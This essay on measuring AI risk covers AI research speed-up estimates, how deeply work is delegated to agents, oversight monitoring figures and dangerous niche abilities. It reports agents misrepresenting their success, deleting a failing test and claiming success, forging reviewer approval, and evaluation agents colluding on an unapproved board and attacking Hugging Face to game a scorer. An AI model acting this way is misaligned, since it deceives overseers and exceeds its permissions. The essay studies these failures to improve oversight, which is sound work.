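If a model has a 65% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, using it saves time on average only if checking its work takes less than 5.2 hours. Reviewing a short program might take one hour, so the model would save a lot of time. But if the reviewer has to repeat most of the analysis to find a subtle mistake, using the model could make the work slower. So the time a worker saves has to be measured separately, as does the time an agent runs before anybody checks it.

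Task scores do not measure adoption. A model's scores are the same before it has any customers as they are once a hospital or power company depends on it.

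## Measuring how much AI speeds up real work and AI research

Studies measure how much AI speeds up work by comparing people who work with it to people who work without it. The result is a speed-up, such as 1.5 times as much work in a day. For most dangers a speed-up is a poor proxy, since faster invoicing, for example, doesn't bring an office closer to building a pathogen. The exception is the threat model in which AI improves AI faster than people can follow. In that case, AI's usefulness to AI researchers is itself the danger, so a policy can be keyed to it directly.

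Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that such a feedback loop could produce dangerous abilities before the defences against them, especially if safety research is harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure. Governments would also have less time to understand each new system before the next arrived. Faster research could also do good, for example by producing better forecasts of attacks before better weapons. A high speed-up is therefore necessary for this kind of harm but doesn't guarantee it.

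### Trials with software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They then recorded how long each task took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Kwa (2026), in an analysis for METR, notes that the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

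The slowdown finding is now out of date, because it was measured with the tools of early 2025 and developers who were partly new to them. The developers' mistaken self-estimates still matter, because companies often measure speed-up by asking their staff, and these developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

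METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long the first task had taken.

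A randomised trial is the most trustworthy way to measure a speed-up, but it needs people who will work without AI, and they become harder to find as AI becomes more useful. This is a problem for anyone who wants to write a threshold based on speed-up. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

### The bottleneck formula

Even an exact figure for coding would not be a figure for research. AI researchers also choose questions, design experiments, wait for results and argue about what they mean. If coding takes up a share f of their time and becomes s times faster, and nothing else changes, the speed-up of the whole job is

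$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and coding becomes 8 times faster. Coding then takes one-sixteenth of the original total time, so the whole job takes 56.25% as long and is about 1.78 times faster. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the overall speed. According to The Decoder, human review of code has become this kind of bottleneck at Anthropic.

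The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but figures from Anthropic suggest that they don't. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding were half of the job and the mix of work stayed fixed, code output could not have doubled, however fast coding became. Either people have changed how they do research, or much of the extra code meets needs that didn't exist before.

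Kwa worked out what the eightfold figure would imply if each line were worth as much as before. (Others at METR disagree with the analysis.) The simplest version uses a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which research output depends on code and on everything else, each weighted by its original share of the time:

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

U is the researcher's speed-up, M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This is higher than 1.78 because code that takes little time to produce can replace some of the other work. For instance, a researcher might run a quick experiment instead of spending an afternoon deciding whether it was worth running.

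Nobody knows how well code can replace other research work, but Kwa found that the answer hardly changes the estimated speed-up of research, which stays between 2.75 and 2.91 times. If code is a poor replacement, code output can have grown eightfold only if coding became about 23 times faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, coding need only have become about 5 times faster, because researchers now spend most of their day on it.

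The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, Kwa's speed-up falls to about 2. Researchers may also ask for things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. Kwa settled on a speed-up of about 2.5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

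Code output has since grown far beyond the range where this method gives consistent estimates. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. For a 45-fold increase, Kwa's equations give a speed-up of between 3.7 and 12 times, depending on how well code replaces other work. The estimates agreed for an 8-fold increase only because of a mathematical coincidence near that value.

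### From faster researchers to faster progress

If a company's researchers work four times as fast, its progress speeds up by less than four times, because their experiments also need computers. How much less is in dispute. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported a productivity gain of about 4 times, based on a staff survey. It also estimated that doubling overall progress would require a gain roughly ten times larger than this, or about 40 times.

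Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply from an AI safety organisation, disputes both numbers. Its model of progress in algorithms is

$$\text{research speed} = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where L is the speed-up of the staff and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. If L is 4 and C does not change, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling it would take a staff speed-up of about 5.3 times.

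The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. If the exponent on staff is 0.7, a speed-up of 3.7 would double progress. If it is 0.3, doubling progress would require a speed-up of about 21, which is still only about half of Anthropic's figure of 40.

| Source of the assumption | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 times |
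| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understands its model | About 8 times |
| Redwood Research | About 5.3 times |
| Kwa, counting research alone and not larger training runs | About 3.5 times |

A survey result showing that a company's staff are 4 times as productive with AI would put the company close to Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress if doubling requires a 5.3-fold productivity gain, but far from it if doubling requires a 40-fold gain.

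Redwood Research did not believe the survey either. It guessed, with low confidence, that the speed-up was about 1.55 times, which in its model would make progress less than 20% faster. One problem is that "4 times as productive" has several meanings, and Anthropic did not publish the survey question. It could mean that AI is worth as much as having every employee think, talk and type four times as fast. It could mean that AI is worth as much as hiring three more people for each current employee, which is much less valuable because people in large teams get in one another's way. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which may be true even if half of that work was not worth doing.

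### How companies measure themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside figures on how the company oversees agents and divides its computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report, explains the rating. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including messages and documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 narrow task types at the bottom. Claude investigated how staff did each type of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI works alone), similar to the levels for self-driving cars. At level 4, AI does most of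 a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

By this method, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously. The 26% is a share of work, so it can't be read as a speed-up. If that work had once taken 26% of researchers' time, and Claude now did it instantly while everything else stayed the same, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35. The rating also depends on Claude judging Claude's work, so outsiders would want people to check a sample.

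The share of code that AI writes is easier to measure than how much AI speeds up work, but it is less informative. Tom's Hardware reported a share of more than 80% at Anthropic in mid-2026, and Infobae reported more than 90% for September. A share that high can barely rise, even if the models become much more useful. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with 90% AI-written code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

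OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026. It also announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026) reports that in mid-August, OpenAI's research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. Before June, they ran for less time than the humans worked. The median researcher used about $600 worth of AI output a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

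According to Fortune's summary of Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), agents do three days' work for each day a researcher does. That claim goes beyond the data, which measure how long agents ran. An agent might do a week's work in an hour or spend a night on an approach that fails. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many bottlenecks. Its November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), includes OpenAI's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which come closer to measuring results.

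Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. AI may have helped a great deal with particular releases without changing the long-run trend, or the lab may have changed its mind within weeks. Either way, Google's experience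 shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without a visible change in its rate of progress.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's claims more closely than those of its competitors. In May 2026 METR criticised the evidence in the company's February risk report, which concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees.

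METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the response options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR criticized Anthropic for asking whether AI could fully automate research and overlooking the danger that AI might speed research up substantially well before then. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

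By August, Anthropic was telling the public that AI had made its research much faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the July models was low but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When a measurement is this close to a threshold, reporting it only as "less than 2" hides how close it is, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

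### METR's November assessment

On 5 November METR published a much deeper investigation. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they let it use their models for free.

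Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main result. Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

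| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range when METR varied the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

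METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was at first catching up with OpenAI.

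Readers cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing the company's best methods would speed up the research that worries people. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might still disagree with its conclusion.

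The acceleration became clear only once METR included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. METR's team had not expected to find the acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

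*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate the disputed staff speed-up, if progress really has doubled in speed. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence.) Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If staff and experimental computing power are about equally important, the staff speed-up must be roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, which raises today's estimate to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

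These numbers are evidence against Anthropic's April assumption that doubling progress would require speeding up staff by a factor of about 40. The evidence is inconclusive because Cotra's calculation relies on the same kind of model as Redwood Research's, and staff may be as wrong in estimating a factor of 12 as METR's developers were in estimating 20%. But it is a good reason not to set a threshold on the assumption that most of a staff speed-up doesn't lead to faster progress.

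### The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose

Companies voluntarily released most of this evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls such releases patchy and recommends collecting indicators more systematically. Chan and colleagues had proposed a set of indicators for companies to track in March 2026: how far AI has automated research, whether it helps safety research as much as other research, and whether human oversight is keeping up.

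| Metric | What it helps to find out | Effort for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether AI could automate research, and which kinds | Low |
| Staff surveys | Whether safety teams gain as much as other teams | Low |
| Randomised trials of people and AI | The same, with better evidence | High |
| Headcount, division of computing power, share of spending on capital | How far automation has gone in practice | Low |
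| How researchers spend their time | Extent of automation, and time left for oversight | Medium |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions, and lists of what AI may do | How much oversight the company needs | Low |
| Incidents in which AI subverts controls | Whether oversight is failing | Medium |
| Reviews of past work for errors that people missed | How well oversight worked | Highest |

The share of spending on capital is a useful addition because a company that replaces researchers with AI will spend less of its budget on salaries and more on computers, which should appear in its accounts even if no one admits the change. But the share would also rise if chips became more expensive or the company trained a larger model, so a regulator could not rely on it alone. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics. For example, AI making more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more faults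 in its work would be more worrying than either trend alone.

They also suggest that companies could protect trade secrets by reporting sensitive figures confidentially to a government, which might publish only industry totals. Outsiders could estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources, but they could not find out how researchers spend their time or what decisions they leave to AI.

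### Speed-up as an index

Of all the indexes, the speed-up of AI research is closest to the feared event, if it is measured by the pace of progress. Code counts and agent hours can rise a lot while that pace stays the same, as Google's experience suggests. But METR had to measure the pace of progress with a capabilities index, so this measure of usefulness ends up relying on a measure of general intelligence.

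The two kinds of speed-up also give different amounts of lead time. The share of research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and a company could have acted at 5% or 10%. A doubling in the pace of progress shows up only after months of faster progress. Cotra's simplest extrapolation from METR's result reaches superintelligence within a year, which would leave very little time to install safeguards after a doubling. A threshold of 1.5 times would give more notice in principle, but METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 includes both 1.5 and 2, so nobody could reliably tell which of them a company had passed.

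The index's greatest weakness is that it is hard for outsiders to measure. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and then could not publish most of its best evidence. The company that a limit would restrict also owns the data, chooses the survey questions and decides which models to include. It has conflicting incentives, too. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's claims about code came days after it filed to go public, when a large speed-up would impress investors, whereas a company close to a safety threshold would prefer a small one. A company could manipulate the result without lying outright, because the definitions of productivity are loose enough to support either figure.

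Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research also doesn't show whether a novice could make a pathogen with a model already on sale. Even within AI research, the measured speed-up would be the same for a company whose staff checked every result and one whose staff approved thousands of changes without reading them.

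## Measuring how much is delegated to AI agents

Delegation depth is how much an AI agent does and decides between one human check and the next, including work it passes to other agents. It is greater at a company whose staff approve AI-written changes without reviewing them than at one whose staff check every change. Nobody publishes a single score for delegation depth, but a company can measure its components from its own records.

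| Part | What to count |
|---|---|
| Distance between checks | Minutes and actions from one human look at the work to the next |
| Advance approval | Share of actions that a person allowed before knowing what they would be |
| Reversibility | Share of actions that nobody can undo, and the cost of undoing the rest |
| Permissions | Files, accounts, money and machines that the agent can reach |
| Layers | Levels of agents beneath the one a person instructs, and how many agents each one directs |

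An agent can score high on one of these parts and low on another. An agent that sorts a photo archive overnight might take 20,000 actions without a check, but if it works on a copy, the owner can discard the result. An agent checked every two minutes can still do lasting damage in one action if it has the payroll password. A combined score would need weights, and nobody has a good basis for choosing them, so it is safer to report the parts separately.

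### How layers multiply

Suppose a person instructs one agent, which directs ten others, each of which directs ten more, and so on. Each agent at the bottom takes 50 actions and leaves a record that takes ten minutes to read.

| Layers below the first agent | Agents at the bottom | Time for one person to read their records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 2 | 100 | About 2 working days |
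| 3 | 1,000 | About 21 working days |
| 4 | 10,000 | About 208 working days |

With three layers of delegation, one instruction leads to 1,000 agents working at the bottom layer. A reviewer can read 48 of their records in an eight-hour day, just under 5% of the total.

How much a reviewer misses depends on how often agents go wrong. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research lab Transluce, Zhang (2026) found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. At that rate, 20 of the 1,000 agents would do so, and a reviewer who picked 48 records at random would have a better than one in three chance of missing all 20.

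The reviewer could save time by reading only the summaries from the ten agents at the top, but those summaries may be wrong. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. Using other agents as reviewers takes little human effort and probably catches many errors, although Zhang also found agents that falsely claimed a review agent had approved their work.

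### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed public data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studied millions of interactions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and through the interface that customers use to build their own software on Claude. In Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

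The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns changed most. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell to about 42. The rise was smooth. If better models alone had caused it, it should have come in jumps as Anthropic released them. Anthropic concludes that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

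That conclusion makes delegation harder to use as a warning sign. If users are delegating less than current models can handle, delegation can increase sharply without any new model for a safety team to test.

As users gained experience, they more often let Claude act without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction.

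Approving every step may not be much of a safeguard. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. But a company that counted each approval as a human check would report very little delegation, even if nobody had read the requests. Anthropic advises policymakers not to require approval of every action, and it has a commercial interest in this because its product works better without such a rule. Its evidence still supports the advice, at least for software, where users can test the result. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

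Among customers who build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Across all tasks, 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figures for human involvement are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

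Even when only a small share of actions are irreversible, their number can be large. The 1,000 agents in the example take 50,000 actions in total, so if 0.8% are irreversible, that is 400 actions.

Anthropic could not reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, so it saw single actions but not the chain of agents behind them. The study therefore does not measure how many layers of agents were involved, which is the part of delegation depth that can grow fastest.

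These levels of autonomy are also almost certainly out of date. At OpenAI in August, agents ran for about three times as long as researchers worked, so a researcher who only watched would have seen about a third of the work as it happened. OpenAI reports that its researchers often run several sessions at once and give agents increasingly complex tasks, though people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

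### Why turn length is not a time horizon

When Anthropic did its study, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Anthropic rightly warns against comparing this with the 42-minute turns to judge how much of the model's ability people were using. The five hours is how long the tasks would take a human, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude actually ran. METR also tests models with nobody to consult and no real consequences, whereas in ordinary use a turn ends whenever Claude stops to ask something, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

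Turn length can also fall while delegation grows, which makes it a poor measure of delegation. Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. A 40-minute turn sped up by that much would last 16 minutes but contain just as many unchecked actions. An agent that splits an hour's work evenly among ten others running at the same time may finish in six minutes. A regulator who saw turns shrink from an hour to six minutes might think that people were supervising more closely, when in fact the agent had split the work among other agents. Counting the actions that all the agents involved take between checks avoids this error.

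### Anthropic's figures on oversight

The figures on AI research that Anthropic published in September 2026 also cover how well the company oversees its own agents. IT之家 describes two monitoring systems. The first examines actions before the agent carries them out and can block or change them. In August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000. The second examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. The roughly 50 with the highest priority go to a person.

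People therefore read about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. At ten minutes each, 50 transcripts would take one employee a little over a working day, though real transcripts may be far longer. If agent activity doubled and people still read 50 a week, the share they read would halve, but the percentage of blocked actions might not change.

The block rate is also hard to interpret because a rate of 0.002% could mean either that the agents almost always behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends figures that would help distinguish the two. A company can plant synthetic attacks among the transcripts, then report what fraction reach a human reviewer, what fraction the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It should also report what share of its agents' output it monitors. If a company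 reported that 90 of 100 planted attacks reached a reviewer within an hour, outsiders would learn much more than they could from a count of flags.

Such tests would need to be repeated regularly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening in new models, some faster than the institute had expected. A company's monitoring could therefore get worse even if its monitoring budget and reported figures stayed the same.

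### Levels of autonomy, and agents that delegate

Some researchers prefer a ladder of levels to a list of counts. Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed one in 2025, which Anthropic's February study cites. It has five levels, named after what is left for the person to do:

1. **Operator:** the person directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** the two plan and work together.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks the person for advice or preferences.
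4. **Approver:** the agent turns to the person only for permission or when it gets stuck.
5. **Observer:** the person can watch the agent and stop it, but the agent does not need them.

On this scale, autonomy depends partly on how people choose to deploy a model. A Claude Code user who turns on automatic approval moves from approver towards observer, even though the model is the same. But the scale describes one person and one agent. In the example with three layers, the person might be an approver for the agent at the top and barely an observer of the thousand agents at the bottom.

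*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes a framework for agents that break up a goal and hand the parts to others. The framework draws on how human organisations delegate and is meant to improve on current methods, which the paper describes as too ad hoc and brittle for real deployments. Another proposal, *AESP* (2026), summarises the framework's concerns as permissions, monitoring, verifiable task completion, and trust and reputation. It turns them into a protocol for agents that do business on a person's behalf, with eight fixed policy checks, a queue for human review, commitments that both parties sign, and identity certificates.

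This work is a useful correction to counting layers alone, because two chains with three layers each can carry different risks. In one chain, each agent passes on only the permissions needed for one task, and somebody can verify every result. In the other, each agent passes on all its permissions, so a mistake at the bottom could reach anything the first agent could reach.

Tomašev and colleagues also observe that an agent's usefulness increasingly depends on how well it delegates. If so, developers have a commercial reason to lengthen these delegation chains.

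### What each kind of measure misses about autonomy

A score for general intelligence does not measure a model's permissions or access. A model with an ECI score of 150 keeps that score whether it answers questions in a chat window or administers a bank's servers. A regulator who tracks only the score will therefore miss the change when a bank gives the model access to its servers. Intelligence measures are still useful because ability limits what a model could do with any permissions, including ones it obtains for itself. This is a good reason to test capable models before giving them access.

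Usefulness scores measure the result, not the unchecked steps an agent took to reach it. An automatic scorer may give an agent that deleted a failing test the same mark as one that fixed the program. A productivity measure can even rise when oversight falls. Where human review is the bottleneck, as it is at Anthropic, a company can raise its output immediately by reviewing less.

Delegation depth fills both gaps, but it only measures delegation that has already happened. If a hospital lets an agent change prescriptions, the index rises at the moment patients are exposed, so it gives no advance warning. Applying the rule to the decision to delegate would partly solve this, because the hospital can put safeguards in place before it grants permissions. A hospital cannot make a model less capable, but it can choose which permissions to grant and withdraw them in minutes. Of the measures considered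 so far, delegation is the one the organisation using the AI controls most directly, as long as agents stay within their permissions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded those limits. The company had started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

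Because of faults in the evaluation, many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. This was apparently why they attacked Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

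The agents also created layers of delegation that OpenAI had not planned. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. METR sampled 30 agents' runs at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with this one coordinator. The evaluation's design had each agent working alone on a single task, with no agents beneath it. A measure of delegation based on that design would have recorded no layers, even though the agents' actual traffic would have shown an organisation forming.

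The investigators then ran into the reading problem from the earlier example. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as "often-unreliable".

Traffic between agents could have given the clearest warning. The first message on the main board appeared on the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. The attack began on 11 July, so a monitor that counted messages between agents would have given more than two days' notice. That is too short to install new security but plenty of time to stop a test. The threshold would also have been unusually easy to set, because isolated agents should not exchange any messages. But somebody would have had to think of counting them, and OpenAI had assumed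 there were none.

A capabilities index could have given a much earlier but vaguer warning. High hacking scores would have been a reason to contain the evaluation more securely. But those models had the same scores wherever they were used, so no one could have used the scores to predict that trouble would start in this test.

The evaluation was supposed to measure skill at exploiting software flaws, which is a kind of usefulness. If the agents had fooled the scorer, the benchmark would have recorded their cheating as skill, and OpenAI might have concluded that its models had become better at the assigned work.

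Records of past behaviour were a better guide than any of these scores to what the agents would try to do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects earlier cases, including 21 from Anthropic's published safety evaluations of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR also found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating in its own tests of models that companies had shared with it. These records gave reason to expect that agents with impossible tasks would target the scorer, but they were a much weaker basis for predicting that hundreds of agents would do so together.

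## Dangerous abilities with little market value

The skill OpenAI's agents used to attack Hugging Face has a legitimate market, since companies pay people to probe their security. Helping someone make a pathogen has no such market. Hardly anyone asks a model to do it, and developers train their models to refuse. An ability like this could grow for years without affecting any measure that averages over paid work.

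### One task in ten million

Suppose a model attempts ten million tasks in a month and completes nine million of them. Each failure costs the user $10, mostly in wasted time. One of the completed tasks helps someone cause $1 billion in damage.

| | Tasks | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 1,000,000 | $10 million |
| Harmful success | 1 | $1 billion |

That one task accounts for 99% of the harm, but completing it raises the model's completion rate by only 0.00001 of a percentage point.

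Suppose the developer releases a better version that completes 95% of tasks. Ordinary failures cost $5 million less, and every measure of usefulness improves. But if the new version helps two attackers instead of one, total harm almost doubles.

Looking more closely at usage would not help much. An auditor who read a random million of the ten million tasks would have a one in ten chance of seeing the harmful one. If the model refuses every dangerous request, the records will contain no dangerous use, however much the ability has grown. The developer finds out about that ability when somebody gets around the refusals or steals the model.

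Safety benchmarks often have the same weakness. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 graded harm by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Most of these benchmarks would count a rude remark and a recipe for a weapon as one failure each.

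Company frameworks avoid this problem by measuring how useful a model is to an attacker instead of how useful it is on average. Uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without the model, can detect a dangerous ability that has no market value, but someone first has to decide which attacker and which task to study.

### When a missing ability is reassuring

General intelligence scores can also hide a large gain in one dangerous ability, because they average results across many subjects. Suppose an index averages 40 benchmarks, one of them on virology, and a model's virology score rises from 30% to 90% while its other scores stay the same. The index rises by only 1.5 points. A specialised system may have no score, because a program that designs proteins can't answer questions about law.

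A system can be dangerous without being good at most things, so a low general score is not enough to reassure us. An AI's inability to do something makes people safer only if the threat depends on that ability. Chess programs beat grandmasters by searching far more moves, without matching their intuition. Go programs much stronger than any professional had a blind spot that let ordinary players beat them. Anyone who waited for these programs to master every part of the game would have noticed their strength far too late.

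GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues. That is a serious handicap for an agent that has to run a company for a year, but it hardly matters to someone who asks it fifty chemistry questions in an afternoon. A gap in a model's abilities also stops protecting against misuse once the attacker, or another program, can fill it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes general-purpose agents that can now do some of the work of operating specialised biological design tools. More people can therefore use those tools, and experts can test many more designs. Scoring the agent's general ability or testing the tool alone would not reveal what the two can do together.

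### Biology in the laboratory

People who doubt that chatbots could help a novice make a biological weapon most often point to the lack of hands-on laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on safe tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

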